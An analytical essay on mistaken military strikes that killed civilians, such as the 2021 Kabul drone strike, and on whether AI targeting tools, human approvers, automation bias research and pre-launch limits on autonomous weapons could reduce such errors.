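On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians, a US drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard. General Kenneth McKenzie explained the decision in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). His forces had received more than 60 threat reports in 36 hours, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly. That morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound linked to the local branch of Islamic State. Drones followed it for eight hours and recorded men moving bags and jugs. One of the bags was a computer bag, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the airport bomber had used one too. The strike team concluded that the car was carrying a bomb.

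The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were water containers, according to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*. One of his stops was his employer's office, where colleagues could have explained the whole journey, but the strike team did not know the office was there.

McKenzie said a review of the drone footage also found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report evidence that children were there two minutes before the launch. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, pointed out that he had weeks to study the data while the strike team had hours.

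Central Command put the death toll at 10 civilians, including seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* names all 10, the youngest aged two.

### Five kinds of error

Said blamed the Kabul strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The table divides what went wrong in the four strikes into narrower categories.

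| Error | Fuel tankers | Kunduz hospital | Al-Jadida | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | K. mistook villagers for insurgents | The crew mistook a hospital for a Taliban-held compound | None: the snipers were real | The team mistook an aid worker for a bomber |
| Unseen civilians | The video showed people but not who they were | Patients and staff were indoors | At least 101 people were on the lower floors | Children were in the courtyard |
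| Information that did not reach the decider | Villagers were collecting fuel | The site was on the no-strike list | Residents knew about the shelter | Colleagues knew the driver's job |
| Early belief that survived contrary evidence | No clear sign | The crew returned to the hospital after finding the real target | No clear sign | The team read ordinary errands as preparations |
| Pressure of time | K. feared an attack on his base | The crew took off early, and the ground troops were exhausted | Snipers were firing on Iraqi soldiers | The team expected another bombing |

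The table cannot show how common each error is. In 2021, Azmat Khan of The New York Times compared the Pentagon's files on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria with evidence from sites she and her colleagues had visited. The Pentagon attributed about 4 per cent of cases to misidentification. At those sites, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In a 2013 study, the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned office had already named it as a primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Estimates of how common misidentification is therefore depend partly on whether anyone visits the site and asks who the dead were.

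Investigated strikes are not a random sample either. Armies investigate some because many people died, or because reporters and relatives kept pressing. It can take a lawsuit to make records public, as it did for 66 pages of the military's Kabul file, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023). When an officer looks again and calls off a strike, there is seldom a public report. The al-Jadida bomb was one of 81 engagements in support of the Iraqi troops that day, and Military Times' *U.S. military* (2017) counts 12 strikes in that district. The four strikes show how people make mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

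They also come from armies that say they were trying to obey the law. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) reviewed six recent conflicts and found that in many cases civilians were the target. A more accurate machine would not protect civilians from a commander who wants to hit them.

### What a machine observer would have changed

Recognition software would probably have repeated K.'s mistake at the tankers if its designers had trained it to classify people around a hijacked tanker as insurgents. It might have picked out smaller figures as possible children, but that would have been difficult from a fast jet at night. In Kabul, software that labelled the jugs as jugs would have been more accurate than the analysts who called them explosives, but someone would still have had to judge whether the jugs were a threat. A program trained to flag bags and containers leaving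 a suspect compound would have supported the analysts' theory.

Software might have done best at spotting the children in the courtyard. It can examine every frame instead of concentrating on the car, and McKenzie's reviewers found figures in the footage. An alert two minutes before launch could have saved all ten people if the software could recognise partly hidden children and somebody acted on the alert. At al-Jadida, better recognition would have helped only if a camera had recorded the families going in.

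A machine could easily have avoided the attack on the hospital by comparing the aim point with the no-strike list. Even a copy several months old would have included the hospital, but it had to be on board because the aircraft had partly lost contact with its headquarters. The crew already knew that the hospital was 300 metres from the coordinates they had been given, so they would have learned nothing new from a program that reported only this mismatch.

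Once the firing had started, people took 19 minutes to match the hospital's reported position with the gunship's aim point, which a program could have done within seconds. An autonomous weapon with no radio link would have been worse, because nobody could have told it to stop.

The effect of early belief is harder to judge, because software doesn't defend a belief out of pride but can still count the same evidence several times. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular white Corolla is carrying a bomb. During the day, a drone records five ambiguous events, such as a man loading a jug, and each is three times as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is not. A program that treats the events as independent multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by three, five times over, which gives odds of 243 to 99, or a 71 per cent chance of a bomb.

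But if all five events happened because the man carries goods for a living, they should count roughly as one. The odds are then 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent. A good design would allow for this, but its designers would first have to think of the innocent explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Said as saying that the correlation of the intelligence probably broke down, rather than the intelligence itself.

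Faster software relieves time pressure only if people use the time it saves for checking. McKenzie said the Kabul strike was not rushed, but he also said his forces, who had watched one car for eight hours, lacked the time to study its driver's normal routine. At the sandbank, a machine that proposed targets sooner would not have made K. accept a low pass, and it might have left less time for doubt. McAvoy and colleagues see this danger in systems that generate targets faster than people can check them.

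### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that robots are worth using if they obey the law of war better than soldiers do, even if they are imperfect. He thinks they might, because a robot does not have to protect itself and so can hold fire until it is more certain. It also feels no fear or anger, can combine information from more sensors than a person can, and could report abuses by the soldiers around it.

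Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger reported more mistreatment. The survey is good evidence that anger and exhaustion matter in face-to-face encounters, but weaker evidence about calls for fire, because the people deciding are often many kilometres away.

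Arkin also points to scenario fulfilment, the psychological term for fitting new information into a story one already believes. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's computers recorded it climbing. This is perhaps Arkin's best example, because the crew had correct data and misread it. The crew over Kunduz made a similar mistake when they found the right compound and then went back to the wrong one.

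The four strikes give mixed support to his point about risk. The gunship's defensive measures made its sensors less precise, and an expendable uncrewed aircraft might have stayed overhead and found the right compound at the start. At al-Jadida, robots could perhaps have replaced the soldiers under fire, which would have given the approver time to consider alternatives to a bomb.

In Kabul, however, the team feared for people at the airport, and a drone's lack of fear would not have made those people safer. An observer's willingness to accept risk helps only if the person in charge uses it. At the sandbank, the pilots were willing to fly low, but their commander refused.

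Arkin's critics reply that many human errors come from bad or missing information, and that machines given the same information would make them too. Anger played no visible part in any of the four decisions. K.'s informant was mistaken, the gunship crew did not have the no-strike list, and the approver in Erbil had no report of the families. A calmer observer with the same information might well have reached the same conclusion. Arkin can answer that machines combine information better, and he would be right about the no-strike list. But a program could not have taken the sheltering families into account if nobody outside al-Jadida had been told where they were.

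Human emotions can also protect civilians. Some of the gunship crew were uneasy and kept asking questions, which gave the commander several chances to notice his mistake, but this saved nobody. A machine that always held fire when the coordinates did not match the building would have done better that night, if nobody had been able to override it.

Critics also worry that a single model could repeat the same error wherever it is used. Suppose 20 crews each watch a different hospital with no visible emblem, and each crew has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a barracks. On average they will attack two hospitals, and it is practically impossible that they will attack all 20. Suppose instead that one model watches all 20, with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it misjudge every hospital of this kind. The average is still two, but there is a 10 per cent chance that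 it will attack all 20.

Software is easier to correct than crews are, because engineers can fix a flaw in every copy, while each crew needs retraining. But the engineers have to learn of the flaw first. Truthout, citing The New York Times, reports that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the Kabul strike and had concluded within three hours that it had killed at least three children. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties that day, but military leaders kept defending the strike and did not admit the mistake for 19 days.

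## What a human approver can check

Armies that use machine observers usually answer worries about mistakes by pointing to the officer who must approve each strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation.

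### What reaches the screen

Suppose the drone's software sends the approver a request to strike the truck by the workshop. The screen shows a close-up of the truck and the men, the label "enemy supply truck" with a score of 0.91, and the distance to the nearest site on the no-strike list. It also shows a recommended munition, an estimate of civilian deaths, and buttons to approve or refuse. This layout is invented, but software described earlier can produce each item.

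The software left nearly everything the drone recorded off the approver's screen. It chose one frame from hours of video and cropped out the clinic. It dropped the second most likely label, "civilian truck", and every detection that scored below its cut-off, possibly including a small figure it scored at 0.3 for "child". It also left out the vehicles it had ruled out, one of which may be the real ammunition truck.

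| Judgement | What this screen offers | What else the approver would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a truck? | A clear close-up | Usually nothing |
| Is the truck serving the enemy? | Only the software's label | Video of where it has been, an intercepted call or an informant |
| Are the men fighters? | Uniforms or weapons, if visible | Evidence of what they are doing and for whom |
| Is a protected site nearby? | Sites on the no-strike list | A wider picture and recent local reports |
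| How many civilians might die? | One number | The assumptions behind it, including who is in the workshop and whether the cargo could explode |
| What is the truck worth? | Nothing | Whether the mortar is firing, and at what |
| Has anything changed? | Nothing, because the picture is a still | Live video until the munition lands |

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack on a vehicle that software had detected. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Recognition software from Project Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and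 blew off his right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but gave no information about who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to find out.

According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that users of its MetaConstellation platform, which combines data from many sensors, can question a recommendation in plain English. An approver could ask such a system for the uncropped video or the date of a record, if the system had kept them.

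### One minute for each request

An approver who receives 60 requests an hour from machines and takes no breaks has one minute for each. The table gives invented but fairly modest times for checking the request about the truck.

| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Watch uncropped video of the truck, the men and the clinic | 2 |
| Compare a recent image with the records and see how old they are | 2 |
| Ask headquarters whether the mortar is still firing on the evacuation road | 1 |
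| Look for newer reports about families in the workshop | 3 |
| Have the drone film the truck from the other side | 5 |
| Consider a smaller munition, a later strike and the risk from the cargo | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** |

One approver could handle four such requests an hour, so 60 an hour would need 15 approvers. If assistants made the enquiries while the drone was flying round the truck, the first five checks would take a total of five minutes and the whole review would take seven. Sixty requests an hour would then need seven approvers, each with assistants. A single approver would have one minute for each request, which is only enough time to watch half of the uncropped video or make the call to headquarters.

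Not every request needs the full set of checks. Suppose 50 of the 60 concern tanks in empty fields, and the approver can safely deal with each in 20 seconds. That takes about 17 minutes and leaves 43 for the other ten. Each of those then gets a little over four minutes, which is much better than one but still short of seven. This only works if the requests are sorted correctly. If software does the sorting and puts the truck among the easy cases, the approver will spend only 20 seconds on it.

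The first day of the war against Iran involved more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds or less, which suggests how fast requests can arrive. Many officers shared that work and had prepared some of it beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school in Minab.

A supervisor in combat may also be doing another job. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about drones that accompany fighter pilots, describes a scenario in which a drone rapidly gives its pilot a list of targets that wrongly includes a civilian aircraft. The pilot might overlook the mistake in the rush. This scenario is hypothetical, but experiments have tested what people do with a machine's advice when they are unsure.

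### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a flight simulation a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments they had been told were always right. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

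*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on trust in AI advice about lethal force. In the first, 135 volunteers played a drone operator for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The volunteers answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

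When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their decision about the missile went against their own first identification. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

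Volunteers were told in the robot's introduction that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. Armies give much the same assurance about human approval, but here it did not prevent the reversals. In the second experiment, which varied how humanlike an on-screen robot was, people again gave way in most disagreements. They trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

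These volunteers were remembering symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to imitate how armed forces identify targets. The volunteers could not look at the marked image again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only 55 per cent. Someone that unsure has good reason to defer to an adviser known to be accurate. The volunteers' mistake was to assume their adviser was accurate without any evidence. An approver who has never seen the software's error rates for towns could easily make the same assumption.

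People were less likely to switch from ally to enemy, and so to killing, than from enemy to ally. They were also more likely to change their answer when it had been wrong. Both findings make the results less bleak, but the robot's agreement raised people's confidence by an average of 16 per cent, even though it was random. An approver who glances at the truck, thinks "probably military" and then sees the label may become more confident for equally poor reasons.

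*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser in a command-post simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then used a five-point scale to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. They chose once without advice, again after being advised to minimise total deaths by sacrificing civilians, and a third time after receiving the opposite advice.

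Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first piece of advice, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. Sixteen ended up where they had started. The advice contained no new facts, only a different view of what mattered. The robot swayed 20 of its 41 cadets and the human adviser swayed 10 of 21, nearly the same share. The result is evidence that advice can change military judgements about civilian lives, but only weak evidence that cadets defer more to machines than to people. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

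On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the soldiers had about one minute to decide, roughly as long as the approver has. Their training had focused on recognising general kinds of threat rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Unlike the soldiers, who believed a missile was coming at them, an approver looking at a truck by a workshop can seldom justify a rushed decision as self-defence.

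Making the software more accurate can make its remaining mistakes harder for the approver to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed the object 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in 100 did. An approver whose software is right in 99 requests out of 100 is also looking for something rare, the one mistaken request. More accurate software would probably still cause fewer wrongful strikes overall, but the approver would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

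### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of rapid approval come from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 they reported on Lavender, a system they said rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

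The second report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then received approval to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

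If reviewers confirmed only that the target was male, they could catch only the cases where Lavender had marked a woman. According to the officers, the system sometimes marked police and rescue workers, or people who shared a name with a militant or were using his old phone. Nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. If 100 out of 1,000 marked people were mistakes, and assuming 95 of those were men, the check would remove only five of the mistakes.

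The Israeli army denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the conditions of international law and army directives. The army's account and the officers' could both be partly true, because a rule may require an independent examination while officers spend 20 seconds on it. Several officers described pressure to produce more targets. Records of how long reviews took and how often officers refused targets would help settle this, but the army included neither in its reply.

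The Gospel's output is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the system had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year. That rate alone does not show that review was hasty, though critics often cite it as proof. Giving each target the 15 minutes of checks in the table would take 25 hours of work a day, which a few officers could cover in shifts. Whether the rate is alarming depends on how many reviewers there were, which Kochavi did not say.

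### Somalia after Maven

Maven reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme. Shabibi's analysis, which the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares strike counts in the country for the two years before that month and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

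| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and speed up attacks. The figures support the headline of The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) only as a statement about timing, not as evidence that AI caused the rise.

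Other changes could explain the rise. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Any of these could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths in each.

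The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived would be a fairer test of the software, though the numbers would be small. The way people counted the dead may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and 2019 falls in the "after" period.

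The most serious gap is that the military does not disclose which strikes used Maven. If the software helped with only ten of the 153, it could hardly have caused the rise. If it helped with most of them, analysts could at least compare those strikes with the rest. The Intercept concedes that it is nearly impossible to draw large conclusions about AI's role without this information. Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia is fair, but the same secrecy would hide any such evidence.

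Early approvers may have had unreliable detections to judge from. Manson writes that in new terrain and uncertain conditions the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects, and at times less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures are not specific to Somalia. The first models were trained on drone video from Somalia, so they may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

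Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny reports that the article contained no response from the Pentagon. In 2020 the US military's Africa Command told The Intercept that it was assessing allegations submitted by Airwars and reassessing several others. By then it had acknowledged two civilian deaths, from a strike in April 2018. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards may also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, which would make the official civilian death count less useful as a check.

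### Measures that could improve review

An independent source, such as an intercepted call, can show that a label is wrong, but the approver has to look at it, preferably before seeing the label. Having it on the screen is not enough, since the volunteers in Skitka's study had reliable instruments in front of them and still followed the computer.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants made choices about food with an AI adviser. Some had to decide before seeing its recommendation, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were given a recommendation with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Holbrook's volunteers also decided first, yet most changed their answer when the robot disagreed.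 One likely reason is that they had no way to check. Asking approvers for a first opinion should work better if they can return to the video when the machine disagrees.

Aviation research gives some support for showing the approver the system's uncertainty. In *Supporting Trust Calibration* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots in a simulator a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to change their response when its advice failed. But an uncorrected confidence score could be far too high over the town, and displaying it would then make the approver's judgement worse.

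Making approvers explain their decisions may help too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer automation errors when they were answerable for their accuracy or their overall performance. An army could apply this by requiring a written reason for each approval. If the form offers a menu of stock reasons, approvers will soon choose one without thinking. A question such as "What connects this truck with the mortar, and how old is that information?" is harder to answer without looking at the evidence. Answering it also takes time, perhaps half of the minute the approver has.

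Of these measures, letting approvers refuse without penalty has the least evidence behind it, although the others depend on it. An approver who discovers that the report about the truck is two days old may still approve the strike if refusing will bring a reprimand. The gunship crew at Kunduz asked several good questions and still fired on the hospital, and officers who used Lavender said their superiors shouted for more targets. These cases suggest that pressure from superiors can make a check ineffective, but no experiment has compared military approvers who faced a penalty for refusing with those who did not.

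An army could test its approvers by mixing requests with known mistakes into training exercises. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. Staff then see weapons more often, and managers can measure how often they miss them. For an approver, the planted mistake might be a truck whose record is out of date or a clinic missing from the no-strike list. The army could also use the results to find out how many requests an hour its approvers can handle before they start missing such mistakes.

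### Whether faster software frees time

Supporters of military AI argue that software should take over searching, sorting and calculating so that people can spend longer on the hard decisions. This could help with some of the checks in the table. Software could have the recent image and the latest reports ready before the approver opened the request, which would save several minutes without removing any judgement.

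*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that demands for "meaningful human control" over military machines assume fairly simple machines and lead to micromanagement. It proposes instead to extend mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept while leaving the method to them. A commander would set the purpose and limits of an operation without reviewing every step a machine took.

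Mission command depends on trust, and the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on ties trust to a subordinate's competence at the assigned task. They accept that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A commander might reasonably trust software to search a road for tanks but not to decide who the men at the workshop are. They argue from concepts and an imagined operation, so they do not show that officers with such software spend more time on hard decisions.

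How much time a human approver has for judgement depends largely on how many requests the software generates. Suppose an approver handles six requests an hour, spending eight minutes on each looking things up and two on judgement. If software cuts the eight minutes to one and the number of requests stays the same, the approver has nine minutes for judgement. At 20 requests an hour, the approver is back to two minutes. At 60, looking things up takes the whole minute available for each request and leaves no time for judgement.

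The faster decisions that armies advertised in their 2026 exercises do not show whether software gave approvers more time to check each request or led commanders to send them more requests. A useful trial would give the same scenarios to similar staffs, some with software and some without, and plant mistakes in a known share of the requests. Researchers would record how many mistakes each staff caught, how often it asked for another look, and how long it spent assessing people's status and the expected harm. They would run the trial once with a fixed number of requests and once with commanders free to increase it. If staffs with software caught more mistakes in both versions, the military case for the software would be strong. If they did so only when the number was fixed, the army would need to limit how many requests each approver receives.

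## Limits set before launch and the rules states apply

An approver with one minute for each request can check very little. Another approach is for a commander to decide before launch, when there is more time, what kind of target the weapon may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times. Nobody then reviews the individual strikes, so protecting civilians depends on the commander being right about everything the weapon could encounter within those limits.

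### What each limit can do

Suppose the commander wants a loitering munition to find the vehicles that supply the mortar. The limit on the type of target most affects whether a strike will be lawful. The ICRC points out that a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. A weapon sent to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. Restricting the munition to tanks would protect nearly every driver in the town, but the munition could not then attack the ammunition truck, and the commander would need another way to stop the mortar.

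A geographic limit can keep the munition away from the clinic and other sites on a no-strike list, or confine it to a road that civilians seldom use. It does not protect civilians who enter the permitted area, so the commander also has to know who uses the road.

A limit on the number of strikes reduces the harm from a bad target profile. If each strike has an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, a weapon with ten strikes has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. If the profile also matches bread vans, the mistakes are not independent, and the same weapon may hit every bread van it finds. If the weapon has to stop after one strike, somebody has a chance to look at the result.

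Most autonomous weapons in service already work within tight limits. The ICRC finds that they attack objects that are military by nature, away from civilians. Many are also fixed in place. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles has one kind of target and a small area to defend. Each engagement lasts seconds, and an operator can switch the gun off. Its record is weak evidence of how a munition that searches a town for an hour would perform.

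### How quickly a check becomes out of date

Suppose an observer confirms at ten o'clock that a stretch of road contains no civilians, and the commander launches at once. Civilians enter the area on average once every two hours, at random. The probability that nobody has entered after *t* hours is

P = e^(−*t*/2).

The probability that the area is still clear is 92 per cent after 10 minutes and 61 per cent after an hour. The table also includes an area four times as large, which civilians enter four times as often.

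| Time since the check | Original area still clear | Larger area still clear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 2% |

A commander's confidence that an area is still clear depends on the area multiplied by the time. A commander who makes the area four times as large has to cut the time to a quarter to be equally confident. In the original area, a commander could allow about six minutes and still be 95 per cent sure that it was clear, or 72 seconds to be 99 per cent sure.

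Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, and cites a report that it can search for two and a half hours. If civilians arrived at the same rate, the original area would have a 29 per cent chance of still being clear after a search that long. If the commander launched because the area was empty, that reason probably no longer holds, although a civilian in the area is not necessarily in danger, especially from a weapon that attacks only radars.

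The formula is also valid only if the first check was right. If there was a 10 per cent chance that the observer had missed a family in a roadside building, the probability that the area is clear after 10 minutes falls from 92 to 83 per cent. People also do not arrive at random. Patients leave the clinic together when it closes at noon, and residents come out to fetch water when the shelling pauses. A commander who knows the clinic's hours might reasonably allow a search at eleven and forbid one at noon, even if the average number of arrivals over the day is low.

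Someone watching live video can renew the check every few minutes, but this approach was supposed to replace that supervisor. The link can also fail. The ICRC wants operators to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible. Where they can't, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

### A map in Sweden and a swarm near Bakhmut

Two reported cases show how much the limits set before launch can differ. In 2026 a Swedish drone reportedly chose its own target within an area that people had drawn on a map. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer has described a swarm that went out near Bakhmut, a ruined city in eastern Ukraine, to attack whatever it found.

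The map limited the Swedish drone to a set area. Whether that would be enough in war depends on what else is in that area and which kinds of object the drone can choose. Almost any choice would be harmless on an empty training ground, but in the town, a boundary around the workshop and the road to the mortar would enclose the ammunition truck, the mechanics' own cars and perhaps the ambulance's usual route.

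Taken literally, "whatever it found" sets no limit on targets. The ICRC considers activating an autonomous weapon an indiscriminate attack if the user does not know whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. Parts of the front may well have only soldiers left in them. But if a commander relied on this, the lawfulness of every strike would depend on that belief, and the drones would still have to spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

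The Bakhmut account comes from a drone maker, which has an interest in how capable its drones seem. The swarm may have had a list of permitted targets that the company did not think worth mentioning. To judge either case, an outsider would need to know the target profile, how long the drones could search and who was in the area.

### Earlier treaties on weapons that wait for a target

States have set such limits before. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the navy that laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. Most states then decided these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty that bans those mines. The treaty does not ban mines designed to be triggered by vehicles.

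The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, by contrast, bans most weapons that scatter smaller bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten if each bomb detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC offers these treaties as a starting point for rules on autonomous weapons.

The comparison with landmines is imperfect. Mines do much of their harm because they stay active for years after everyone has stopped watching them. A loitering munition runs out of power within hours, so a time limit is easier to enforce on it. Unlike a mine, however, it can travel to wherever people are.

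### Whether verification can end at launch

A commander who launches an autonomous munition does not know which truck it will find, and so cannot check the truck beforehand, as an officer who orders a shell fired at a particular truck can. This makes it unclear when and how anyone fulfils the duty to verify the target.

The ICRC argues that users must judge every possible strike before launch because only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, and nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active. The judgement has to cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including changes that users could reasonably foresee. Nobody could do this for a large town over several hours. The ICRC sees strict limits as the only way to reduce the possible strikes to a number that a commander can assess.

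Sari argues that verification cannot be complete at that point. He divides it into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target, which he calls individuation. The table applies these elements to the Harpy, which compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile systems, and to a munition that looks for trucks supplying the mortar.

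| Element | Radar-hunting munition | Truck-hunting munition over the town |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Its sensor picks up radar signals in the area | Its camera finds trucks |
| Assessing reliability | Software checks how well a signal matches the library | Software scores how well a picture matches the profile |
| Legal characterisation | People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People can't finish this beforehand, because a civilian truck qualifies only while it serves the enemy |
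| Individuation | The signal identifies this object as such a radar | The shape shows a truck but not what it is carrying |

Sari bases his view on the treaty's wording, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. He also cites military manuals. The British manual requires constant review of target lists, because an enemy headquarters may have moved out of a building since it was listed. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, approval of a target is not enough unless the intelligence behind it stays current.

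Sari argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks machines may never make legal assessments. If people must complete all verification before launch, and part of it concerns an object nobody has found yet, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The alternative is to accept that a machine may do part of the verification. He finds nothing in the treaty that forbids this, although the people who plan or decide on the attack are still bound by the duty to verify.

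The ICRC could reply that a commander who knows every ship in a stretch of sea is an enemy warship has already judged whichever one the weapon finds. The proposed limits would confine autonomous weapons to such situations. The weapon would still have to tell a warship from a decoy, but the ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical task from the legal one, because matching an object to a profile is one way to establish what the law requires attackers to establish.

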